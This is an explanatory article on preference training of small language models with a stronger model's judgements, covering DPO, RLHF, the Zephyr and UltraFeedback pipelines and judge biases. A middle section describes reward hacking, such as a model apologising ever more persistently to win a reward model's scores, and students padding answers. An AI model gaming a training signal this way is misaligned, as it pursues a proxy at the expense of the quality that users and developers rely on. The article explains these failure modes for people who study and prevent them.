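# Preference training of small language models on a stronger model's judgements: methods and failure modes

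## What preference training adds to supervised fine-tuning

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons that mark one answer to a question as better than another. This stage usually follows pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from the web and from books. In SFT, developers train it further on example questions with good answers, until it replies to a question instead of continuing it. Preference training then adjusts which of its possible replies it tends to give. The comparisons once came mostly from paid human raters. For small models, with roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), they now often come from a larger model, called the teacher, and the small model is called the student.

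### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the answer so far, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the answer and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. For example, if the model gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

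These products shrink quickly as answers get longer. An ordinary answer of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of about 10^−29. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The short answer's log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. Differences between log-probabilities are also easy to interpret. If an answer's log-probability rises by 2 during training, the student has become e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write it. Long answers have lower totals than short ones simply because they have more terms, so a low total does not mean that an answer is bad.

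### What imitation leaves out

SFT changes the model's parameters to raise the summed log-probability of the tokens in each example answer. The student usually learns to answer in the right format and roughly the right manner. But an SFT dataset typically has only one answer per question, and training treats every answer as correct, so the student gets no information about which answers are better than others or which are bad.

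*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should have information about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers, which is what faithful imitation of people's writing would produce.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the better answers can make worse answers more probable too. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained OPT-350M, a model of 350 million parameters, on only the better answer of each pair in a public dataset, and tracked the probability of both. The two rose together, and some of the worse answers ended up more probable than the better ones. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a conversational form and often whole phrases, so training that makes one more probable also raises the probability of similar answers, at the expense of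 text that isn't a reply at all. The SFT loss has no term that pushes the worse answer's probability back down.

SFT does more damage when the example answers are mediocre. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) used pairs in which a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the better answer and a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the worse one. SFT on the better answers lowered the scores of two 8-billion-parameter students on almost all tasks, while preference training on the same pairs, with the same hyperparameters, raised their overall performance. This is probably because the students were already stronger than the model they were copying, so copying made them worse, but they could still learn from the difference between the better and worse answers. The setup also favours preference training, since SFT does far less damage when a much stronger teacher writes the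 answers. The experiment doesn't show how large the advantage would be with such a teacher.

A comparison also constrains the student less than an example does. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) works through a toy case with three possible answers and one comparison, in which answer 1 beats answer 2. In the limit, SFT on the winner gives answer 1 a probability of 1 and the others 0. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common method for training on pairs, reaches its lowest loss whenever answer 2 has probability 0 and answer 1 has more than 0, regardless of how the probability is split between answers 1 and 3. The student can therefore keep good answers that are not in the dataset, but it can also shift probability to bad ones, which does happen in practice.

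Preference training doesn't add much knowledge. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes training on fixed pairs as mostly reweighting existing behaviour, since both answers in a pair usually come from behaviour the model can already produce. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints Tülu 3's answers to one question before and after DPO. The model has 70 billion parameters, far more than the students discussed here. The two answers contain similar information, but the later one is longer and full of numbered lists and bold headings, which may or may not be an improvement for the person who asked.

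### Preference pairs and the scores behind them

The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and one rejected. For example, the prompt might be "Can I freeze cooked rice?" Answer A is "Yes, but cool it quickly first and reheat it until it steams." Answer B is "Yes." The generator is the model that writes the answers, and it may be the student or another model. A judge is a model that scores or compares them. If a stronger model's judgements are used as training data, that judge is also the teacher. A developer can also use a judge to evaluate the finished student.

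A verdict for A records a winner and no margin. To get from verdicts to degrees of quality, most methods assume a formula from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward, a hidden score, and the sigmoid turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. A should win about 50 if the scores are equal, and about 95 if its score is 3 higher.

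Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether either answer is good, since two excellent answers and two terrible ones can produce identical data. The formula also assumes that each answer has a single score that applies in every comparison. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. A judge that weighs accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next may well produce verdicts that do not fit this pattern.

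### The older route and the reference model

DPO shortens reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF, developers sample two answers to each prompt from the SFT model and ask raters to pick one. They then train a reward model, often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to predict the raters' choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. Each pair adds −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) to the loss. With the rice scores above, that is 0.31 if the raters chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so reducing the loss moves the scores towards agreement with the raters. Finally, the student writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

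Without some restraint, the last phase would take the student wherever the reward model's numbers are high. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the student that usually dates from the end of SFT:

average reward − beta × KL(student ‖ reference)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over answers that the student writes, of the answer's log-probability under the student minus its log-probability under the reference model. If only two answers are possible, and the reference model gives each 0.5 while the student now gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be 0 if nothing had changed. People often call the divergence a distance, but it depends on the order of the models, and swapping them here gives 0.51. Lambert explains that, in the direction used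 for training, the penalty is large where the student puts a lot of probability on text that the reference model would hardly ever write. The setting beta controls how much the penalty counts against reward.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for restraining the student. The reward model is accurate only around the kind of answers it was trained on, and an unrestrained student can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. They also note that the whole method takes a lot of computation, because it involves training several models and sampling from the student throughout training. DPO starts from the same objective but rewrites it so that the student's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, serve as the reward. This removes the separate reward model and leaves an ordinary classification loss on the pairs. Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the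 first evidence for DPO came from models that would now count as small.

### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

The reward in preference training is a proxy for quality, whether a separate model computes it or DPO leaves it implicit. Optimizing a proxy can go wrong in two ways.

Over-optimisation occurs when further training improves the training signal while true quality stalls or falls. Suppose a parent wants a daughter to read better and counts the pages she reads each evening. For some weeks the count and her reading improve together. Then she starts losing sleep to read more pages, and she takes in less than she did a month before. The count is still rising and nobody has cheated, but it no longer tracks how well she reads. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a large reward model in place of human raters.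 They link it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Reward hacking occurs when the student scores well on the training signal through features other than quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a simple case. A reward model had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies, the model in training apologised more and more persistently, and the run collapsed.

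Much of the literature doesn't clearly separate over-optimisation from reward hacking. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use the terms almost interchangeably, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list over-optimisation among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking as optimising a measure that correlates with the real goal under ordinary behaviour, with the result that performance on the real goal gets worse. In their traffic simulation, average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Once a learning algorithm optimised speed, the correlation broke down and total commuting time increased.

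It is still useful to distinguish over-optimisation from reward hacking, because developers detect and remedy them differently. A developer finds over-optimisation by plotting the training signal beside an independent measure of quality as training goes on. Reward hacking concerns the cause of a high score, so finding it mostly means reading answers. A student model may pad its answers from the first few hundred steps while its accuracy is still rising, which is reward hacking without, so far, any over-optimisation. Stopping training earlier helps with over-optimisation but does nothing about the padding.

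Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert points out that an over-optimised model does improve at what is being measured, but the measure was wrong.

A mostly accurate reward model can still lead training far astray. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), attributes this to where the errors fall. Accuracy on the observed comparisons is an average, but optimisation concentrates on answers whose scores are too high. If a reward model is right about 99 answers in 100 and wildly overrates the hundredth, its average error looks small, but training steers the student towards the hundredth. Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem, since Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that DPO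 students of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters also got better and then worse as they moved away from the reference model.

### Three gaps between what people want and what the student learns

When a teacher model gives the verdicts, the first gap is between what people want and what the teacher prefers. Wang and colleagues describe the target of such training as a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and linguistic biases. For example, a person asking about leftover rice wants to avoid getting ill, but the teacher may favour whichever answer has more headings.

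There is a second gap, between the teacher's preferences and the labelled pairs. An ideal teacher could rank every possible answer to the rice question, but the dataset would record its preference between only two. If neither answer mentions cooling the rice, the label can't reward that advice. The label also doesn't show whether the preferred answer was slightly better or much better. Some labels are noise, and others come from a simple rule used in place of the teacher's judgement.

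The third gap is between the pairs and what the student learns from them. Answer A is more informative than answer B, but it is also longer and contains a warning and two imperatives. Any of these differences would explain the label, and a student that learns to prefer longer answers will fit many other pairs too. Smaller students seem more prone to this. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length alone predicted the implicit reward of their DPO students far better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models.

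## When a small model gains from a preference stage

The value of a preference stage depends mostly on how good the student's SFT data was and on whether the comparisons add anything to it. The best-known evidence in favour comes from Zephyr-7B, a 2023 chat model. The best-known objection is that recipes like Zephyr's use a weaker model to generate the SFT data than to judge the pairs, so gains attributed to DPO come from the better teacher.

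### The Zephyr-7B experiment

In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe how they built the model at Hugging Face without any human labelling. They started from Mistral 7B, which had only been pretrained. For SFT they used about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. They took the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

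The finished model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. This result made the recipe famous, but it doesn't isolate the effect of DPO because the two models differ in almost every way. Tunstall and colleagues isolated that effect in a smaller experiment, in which they trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass through the data for each stage.

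| Training | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

AlpacaEval has 805 questions. For each one, GPT-4 chooses between the student's answer and an answer from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The standard errors on the resulting win rates are between 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points.

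DPO alone failed badly. In one example the model solved a riddle about overtaking a runner, then repeatedly printed the markers that separate turns in a conversation. It had not learned where a reply ends, presumably because both answers in a pair stop where they should, so the difference between them contains no information about stopping. At least for a chat model, SFT has to come before DPO.

The most informative comparison is between DPO and the second round of SFT. Both runs started from the same SFT model and used the same prompts and top-rated answers, but only DPO used the rejected answers. DPO scored 0.81 points higher on MT-Bench, so the extra good answers alone can't explain the gain. The second round of SFT lowered both scores, although Tunstall and colleagues say it had no impact. The scores may have dropped because the best of four answers from a mixed group of models can still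 be worse than what the student already writes.

A developer deciding whether to add the stage will care most about SFT alone against SFT plus DPO, and there the advantage is smaller. It is 0.36 points on MT-Bench and 0.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval, which is well within the error. Tunstall and colleagues call this a large increase on both tests, but their table supports that only for MT-Bench, if at all. (The published model did better than 7.00 because it had more passes of DPO.)

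GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and also graded both tests. A student that has learned GPT-4's preferences will score well when GPT-4 grades it, whether or not people would prefer its answers. Tunstall and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers that may be wrong and models trained on its own output. None of the four runs can show whether the student's answers improved or only moved closer to what GPT-4 prefers.

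### Was the SFT teacher too weak?

Zephyr's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while its preference stage used judgements from GPT-4, a much stronger model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this mismatch explains the gains from such recipes. If it does, a developer could have GPT-4 write the SFT answers and skip the preference stage.

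The experiments used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, which came with answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and Claude then answered the same prompts. Some students were trained with SFT on all the prompts, and others with SFT on 10% of them and then DPO on the remaining 90%. The small SFT share was reasonable because a test with Llama 7B had shown little improvement beyond it. Each preference pair contained one answer from the SFT teacher and one from the student, and GPT-4 or Claude picked the better one. The same model, with the same judging prompt, then graded the students on AlpacaEval. This should favour preference training, which optimises for that grader's choices.

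When GPT-3.5 supplied the SFT answers, DPO on GPT-4's judgements improved on SFT alone for every base model, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points, though Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's answers, with no preference stage, matched or beat this two-stage method for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the SFT answers and the judgements, DPO added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude supplied both.

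Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Training the student to imitate the teacher moves its answers to around the 80th. Preference training on pairs of the student's own answers makes its better answers more likely, but the student ends up well below the teacher because almost none of the pairs contain an answer as good as the teacher's. This explanation only partly fits their main experiments, in which one answer in every pair came from the teacher.

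They also suspected that some base models can't make much use of feedback. To check, they trained Llama 7B on pairs built with Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral on pairs built with Llama's. Llama's win rate was 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral's win rate was 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. With standard errors of about 1.7 points, the source of the pairs made little difference, while the choice of base model changed the win rate by more than 20 points. A developer whose student model performs poorly may gain more from a better pretrained model than from better pairs.

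I think of the objection as settling less than its headline suggests.

The experiments show that the gain from DPO depends on a gap between the SFT teacher and the judge. Many developers have such a gap because they inherit SFT data that they can't regenerate. The comparison slightly favours SFT in that Sharma and colleagues tried several learning rates for SFT but only one learning rate and one beta for DPO. They measured only chat win rate, so the result may not extend to code or mathematics.

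The objection about cost is harder to answer. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, which is a large part of why RLHF relies on comparisons. A language model may need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, since it has to process the prompt and both answers before it gives a verdict. A developer who pays for a strong model's verdicts could often have bought answers for the same money.

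More recent work on code suggests that rejected answers can be useful even when the same teacher writes both the SFT answers and the chosen answers. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for both, with students of 7 to 72 billion parameters, most of them larger than the models discussed here. The rejected answers were programs that failed at least one unit test. When gibberish of the same length replaced them, DPO did little more than continued training on the chosen answers would have done. Failed programs from smaller models worked better than gibberish at every student size, even when shuffled among the prompts. So the students learned something from the failed programs that they had not learned by imitating GPT-4o. However, the labels came from unit tests, which are much more reliable than a teacher's opinion of two essays.

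### How small is too small?

All of this evidence comes from students with at least 7 billion parameters. There is less evidence for students with fewer than 2 billion, and it comes from experiments that are less like Zephyr's.

*MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) trained a medical model of 0.1 billion parameters, first with SFT on multiple-choice questions and then with DPO. Each DPO pair used the correct option from the answer key as the chosen response and an incorrect option as the rejected one. DPO raised the average gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect options from 0.10 to 0.54, so on a typical question the correct option went from about 1.1 to about 1.7 times as probable as an incorrect one. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

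Margins can grow while accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on which option the model rates most probable. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.30 and its nearest rival 0.28, and training moves them to 0.40 and 0.22. The margin is much larger, but the model was already right. On another question, the correct option rises from 0.10 to 0.15 while the most probable option, which is wrong, falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The margin improves, but the model is still wrong. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and didn't supply missing medical knowledge. On MedQA, a set of long clinical cases with four options each, the model reached 28.1%, where guessing gives 25%.

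In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT reached 89.87% accuracy, and SFT followed by DPO reached 90.05%. They ran each setting once, and the 0.18-point difference is about the size of the sampling error on the development set of 40,430 held-out examples, which they also used to pick the best version of each model.

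Feng and Yang's task could hardly have shown a large effect. The model picks one of two labels, and the correct label is always the chosen answer in the preference pair. Let d be the model's raw score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. The SFT loss is then −log sigmoid(d). Their DPO loss leaves out the reference model and uses a beta of 0.2, which makes it −log sigmoid(0.2 × d), the SFT loss with a rescaled score. This also explains why DPO without SFT did almost as well here (89.46%), even though it had ruined Mistral 7B as a chat model.

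Their other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen responses and GPT-2's attempts as the rejected ones. DPO raised the score for overlap with the original by at most 0.28 points, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. But they had only 65 to 325 pairs, so the result could reflect the small dataset as much as the small model. Training all the parameters during SFT mattered more than adding DPO. On the question-matching task, it scored about 2 percentage points higher than SFT with LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the original parameters and training small added matrices.

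Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to ordinary chat training in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. They used GPT-4's UltraFeedback ratings to train SmolLM2 models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Their method, RDPO, adds to DPO the difference between the two answers' ratings, which gets more weight when a setting called beta-1 is smaller. RDPO's answers beat the starting models' answers more than 90% of the time at all three sizes. These win rates are less impressive if the starting models were the pretrained versions, as the paper's links suggest, because a model that has never learned to reply to questions is easy to beat.

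Viano and colleagues found that the best value of beta-1 differed between model sizes. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the best value was 0.1, which gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 23.4%, against 15.1% for the SFT model. At 0.008 the win rate was 15.2%, almost no gain over SFT. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best value was 0.005, one-twentieth of the best value at 7 billion. They also had to retune the methods they were comparing against, and the ranking of methods changed with size. They leave the reason open. If a developer copies settings from a 7-billion-parameter recipe to a much smaller student and sees no gain, the cause may be the settings rather than the student's size.

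These three studies don't establish a minimum size, because none of them takes a sub-billion model through good SFT, trains it on a teacher's verdicts and compares the result with SFT alone. The closest evidence comes from *Index SLM Technical Report*, in which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used more than 300 prompts of their own to compare Index-1.9B, a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, before and after DPO. DPO improved writing and open-ended answers, helped a little with following instructions, and left knowledge and reasoning essentially unchanged. Their explanation is that preference training works best where a judge can recognise a better answer but nobody could list all the right ones.

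### What developers of small open models do

Recent small models use different recipes. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with SFT and then Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO that the developers found more stable and more effective in their own tests. The model can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. For direct answers, the developers used an existing public preference dataset. For reasoning, they used answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the chosen responses and answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the rejected ones, so they needed no judge.

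Scores improved in mathematics, science, coding, chat and several other areas, but the model got worse at handling long documents. Hugging Face traced the decline mainly to an earlier round of reasoning training, and noted that the preference examples were also limited to 24,000 tokens each. The developers fixed the problem by averaging parameters, weighting the preference-trained models at 0.9 and an earlier checkpoint that handled long texts well at 0.1.

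Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, also has a DPO stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused its settings but cut the maximum length from 8,192 to 2,048 tokens, which made training nine times faster. Each DPO run then took five hours on six B200 GPUs. For most teams, labelling, tuning and evaluation will probably cost more than the training run.

Other developers use a strong teacher more directly. In 2025, DeepSeek trained its small R1 models by SFT alone on a much larger model's reasoning, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues would recommend. The same year, Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models on larger models' answers and token probabilities. Reinforcement learning is also common. Hugging Face writes that most existing recipes for models with both a direct and a reasoning mode depend on it.

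### Conditions for and against

A preference stage makes most sense when the student already replies in the right format and the judge can recognise better answers than those in the student's SFT data. It also makes sense when the student already writes as well as the models that produced the available answers. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, 8-billion-parameter students got worse when trained to copy such answers but improved when trained on comparisons between them. A preference stage can also help with code and mathematics, where tests can identify wrong answers without relying on anyone's taste. In chat, the most likely gains are in writing and following instructions.

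If a strong model can write answers to all the prompts, the developer should try SFT on those answers first. DPO is also a poor way to teach a model facts it lacks, and a few dozen prompts are probably too few. A team that can't tune the settings on a model of the student's size, or can't test abilities that the preference pairs don't cover, has good reason to skip the preference stage.

When it is unclear whether a preference stage will help, Zephyr's four-way experiment suggests a small trial. The developer takes one SFT checkpoint and trains one copy with DPO and another with SFT on the chosen answers alone, using the same prompts and a similar amount of tuning for each. A judge other than the teacher then compares both copies with the original checkpoint, over several random seeds. DPO is worth using only if its copy beats both the original and the copy with extra SFT by more than the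 results vary between seeds.

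## Collecting the teacher's verdicts

To build a preference dataset, a developer needs prompts, several answers to each prompt, and a teacher's judgements of those answers. A simple rule then turns the judgements into preference pairs. Two open pipelines are examples of this process. One produced UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Zephyr-7B, and the other produced the preference data for Tülu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

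### How UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 got their labels

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) takes 63,967 prompts from six public datasets that exercise different abilities. One is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A developer who trains on UltraFeedback in its original form can't also test on TruthfulQA, because the training data includes those questions.

For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wanted each family's style to appear in both good and bad answers, so that style alone would not predict quality. They also varied the models' instructions, for example telling them to be especially honest or helpful, which made the answers more diverse.

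GPT-4 then read each prompt with all four answers and scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The judging prompt defined each score, and GPT-4 had to give reasons for its scores. In a separate request for each answer, it wrote a critique and gave one overall rating.

Tülu 3 uses the same basic design with more prompts and newer models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for its 8-billion-parameter model. It has 271,000 prompts, answered by models that include Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. GPT-4o scores the answers, and each pair consists of the highest-scoring answer and a lower-scoring one. Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's labels at about $10,000, or just under 4 cents per prompt, excluding the cost of generating the answers.

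A developer who runs an open model as the judge needs GPU time instead. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) generated and scored answers to all of UltraFeedback's prompts this way, and scoring the answers took about as many GPU hours as generating them. Its method selects which answers are worth judging, which in normal use would reduce the GPU hours spent on judging but not those spent on generating answers.

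Tülu 3's larger dataset doesn't seem to raise scores on standard benchmarks much more than UltraFeedback does. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, on each dataset with DPO. Both versions beat the SFT model on all nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. The Tülu 3 version scored higher than the UltraFeedback version on six of the nine, but by more than one point on only two. These tests are weak evidence of how well a model handles open-ended writing.

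### Separate scores or head-to-head comparisons

The teacher can score each answer separately or compare two answers and pick the better one. Comparing answers doesn't require a consistent scale and can detect small differences, but the teacher has to read more tokens. UltraFeedback's prompts average 185 tokens and its answers 305, so a judge that scores four answers separately reads about 1,960 tokens per prompt. Judging all six pairs of those answers in both orders takes 12 requests and about 9,500 tokens. UltraFeedback compromises by showing the judge all four answers at once and having it score each one, which takes about 1,400 tokens per request. These figures exclude the judging instructions, which are repeated in every request.

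Comparisons also seem easier to sway than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write answers that obeyed every formatting instruction in a prompt, such as using exactly three paragraphs. They then had it rewrite the answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering while still obeying the instructions. They told the judges to consider only whether each answer followed the instructions, so each original should have tied with its rewrite. Depending on the judge, the two answers got equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases when scored separately, but were declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when compared directly.

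In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, rewrote the one the judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The preference flipped about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers directly, and 9% of the time when it scored them separately. The three kinds of rewrite were about equally effective. The judges were Llama and Qwen models, and the two with 70 billion parameters or more were no less susceptible than the two with 3 billion.

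This is good evidence for separate scores, but a judge that gave every answer a 6 would also have passed the first test perfectly. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores can miss subtle differences. This matters little when the answers come from models of very different ability, but more when they all come from the same student, since most of the scores may then be equal. One remedy, which they used, is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge gives a score of 5 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 6 a probability of 0.4, the answer gets 5.4. This requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

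### One rating or several

Cui and colleagues compared UltraFeedback's four criteria with its single overall rating by training 13-billion-parameter reward models on each, along with other public data. Averaged over four datasets, the reward models agreed with human choices 71.0% of the time when trained on the four criteria and 69.9% when trained on the overall rating. Most of the difference came from one dataset. The comparison is also confounded, because GPT-4 saw all four answers together when it scored the criteria but only one at a time when it gave the overall rating.

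I think the better argument for scoring several criteria is that a developer can use the scores separately as well as average them. Suppose a fluent but false answer gets 5 for instruction-following, 2 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, while an honest "I don't know" gets 4, 5, 5 and 1. The false answer has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.75. With separate scores, a developer can refuse to mark any answer as chosen if it scores below 3 for truthfulness, which would be impossible if the teacher had given only an overall rating of 4.

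### From four scores to one pair

The following scores are invented, but they have the same form as UltraFeedback's. The prompt is "Can I freeze cooked rice?"

| Answer | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Yes, but cool it quickly first and reheat it until it steams." | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| 2. "Yes. It keeps for a month or more." | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.50 |
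| 3. "Yes." | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.75 |
| 4. "No, freezing makes rice poisonous." | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |

Under "best against worst", answer 1 is chosen and answer 4 is rejected, with a gap of 3.25 points. Under "best against random", answer 1 is still chosen, but the rejected answer is equally likely to be answer 2, 3 or 4. The gap is then 0.25, 1 or 3.25 points, averaging 1.5.

"Best against worst" gives the most reliable label, since hardly any judge would prefer answer 4. But the student may learn only to avoid blatant errors, which it may rarely make. Pairing the best answer with answer 3 teaches the student to include useful advice. Pairing it with answer 2 gives the least reliable label, because another judge could reasonably prefer answer 2 for saying how long the rice keeps. For Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues chose "best against random" to get more varied pairs and make the training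 task harder. They don't report a comparison of the two rules.

Geng and colleagues give some indication of how large the gap needs to be. They built 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, trained an 8-billion-parameter student on each, and had GPT-4o score samples of the answers from 1 to 5. The students' performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. So a dataset probably doesn't need to pair the best answers with the worst if its paired answers already differ clearly in quality. These gaps are averages over whole datasets, though, so the results don't show that a single pair with a gap of 0.6 is as useful as one with a gap of 3.

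Too little contrast between answers can also cancel out the benefit of a better judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) replaced an older judge with GPT-4.1 and brought in newer generators, but the new data failed at first, probably because the answers had become too similar. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1 picked the final dataset's winners and losers from the answers of 23 open models of widely varying ability. This produced 125,000 pairs. *Olmo 3* added another 125,000 pairs that needed no judge, built from the same two Qwen3 models as SmolLM3's reasoning pairs.

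Storing all the scores is worthwhile whichever rule a developer uses. They take up almost no space, and without them, changing the rule later would mean querying the teacher again.

### How reliable the judge is

To check GPT-4's verdicts, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4's verdicts matched an individual student's 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, because ties were allowed. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a guide to people's preferences as another person, though its verdicts matched the majority view only 68.6% of the time. It did worse on reasoning, code and mathematics, where an expert who worked out the correct answers agreed more with the students than with GPT-4.

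The order of the answers is another source of error. Cui and colleagues tested SteamSHP, a small public model that reads two answers and picks one. On one dataset of human choices, it was right 72.0% of the time when the better answer came first and 38.8% when it came second. Over both orders, it picked the first answer about two-thirds of the time and was right 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance. The problem persists in more capable modern judges. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their experiments partly because those models showed strong order bias.

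The usual way to correct for a judge's preference for the first answer is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and keep the pair only if both verdicts agree. Randomising the order and asking once takes half as many queries. This leaves the wrong labels in place but makes them unrelated to anything in the answers. The student never sees which answer came first, so it can't learn to exploit the judge's preference.

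The judge can still see length, tone and formatting, and swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a preference for longer ones. Telling the judge to ignore such features doesn't seem to work either. Tripathi and colleagues instructed the judge not to let length influence the verdict and to be as objective as possible, but wordier answers kept winning. The Olmo 3 team instead limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens. A developer can control formatting in a similar way, by stripping out headings and bold type before judging or discarding pairs in which only one answer has them.

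A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 was one of the 17 models that generated answers, and it also scored all of them. GPT models got the highest average scores on all four criteria, which could reflect favouritism or just better answers, since they were probably the best models in the pool in 2023. Olmo 3 takes its answers from 23 open models, so the judge never scores its own. This removes the most obvious form of the problem, but some of those models may still have learned from GPT answers.

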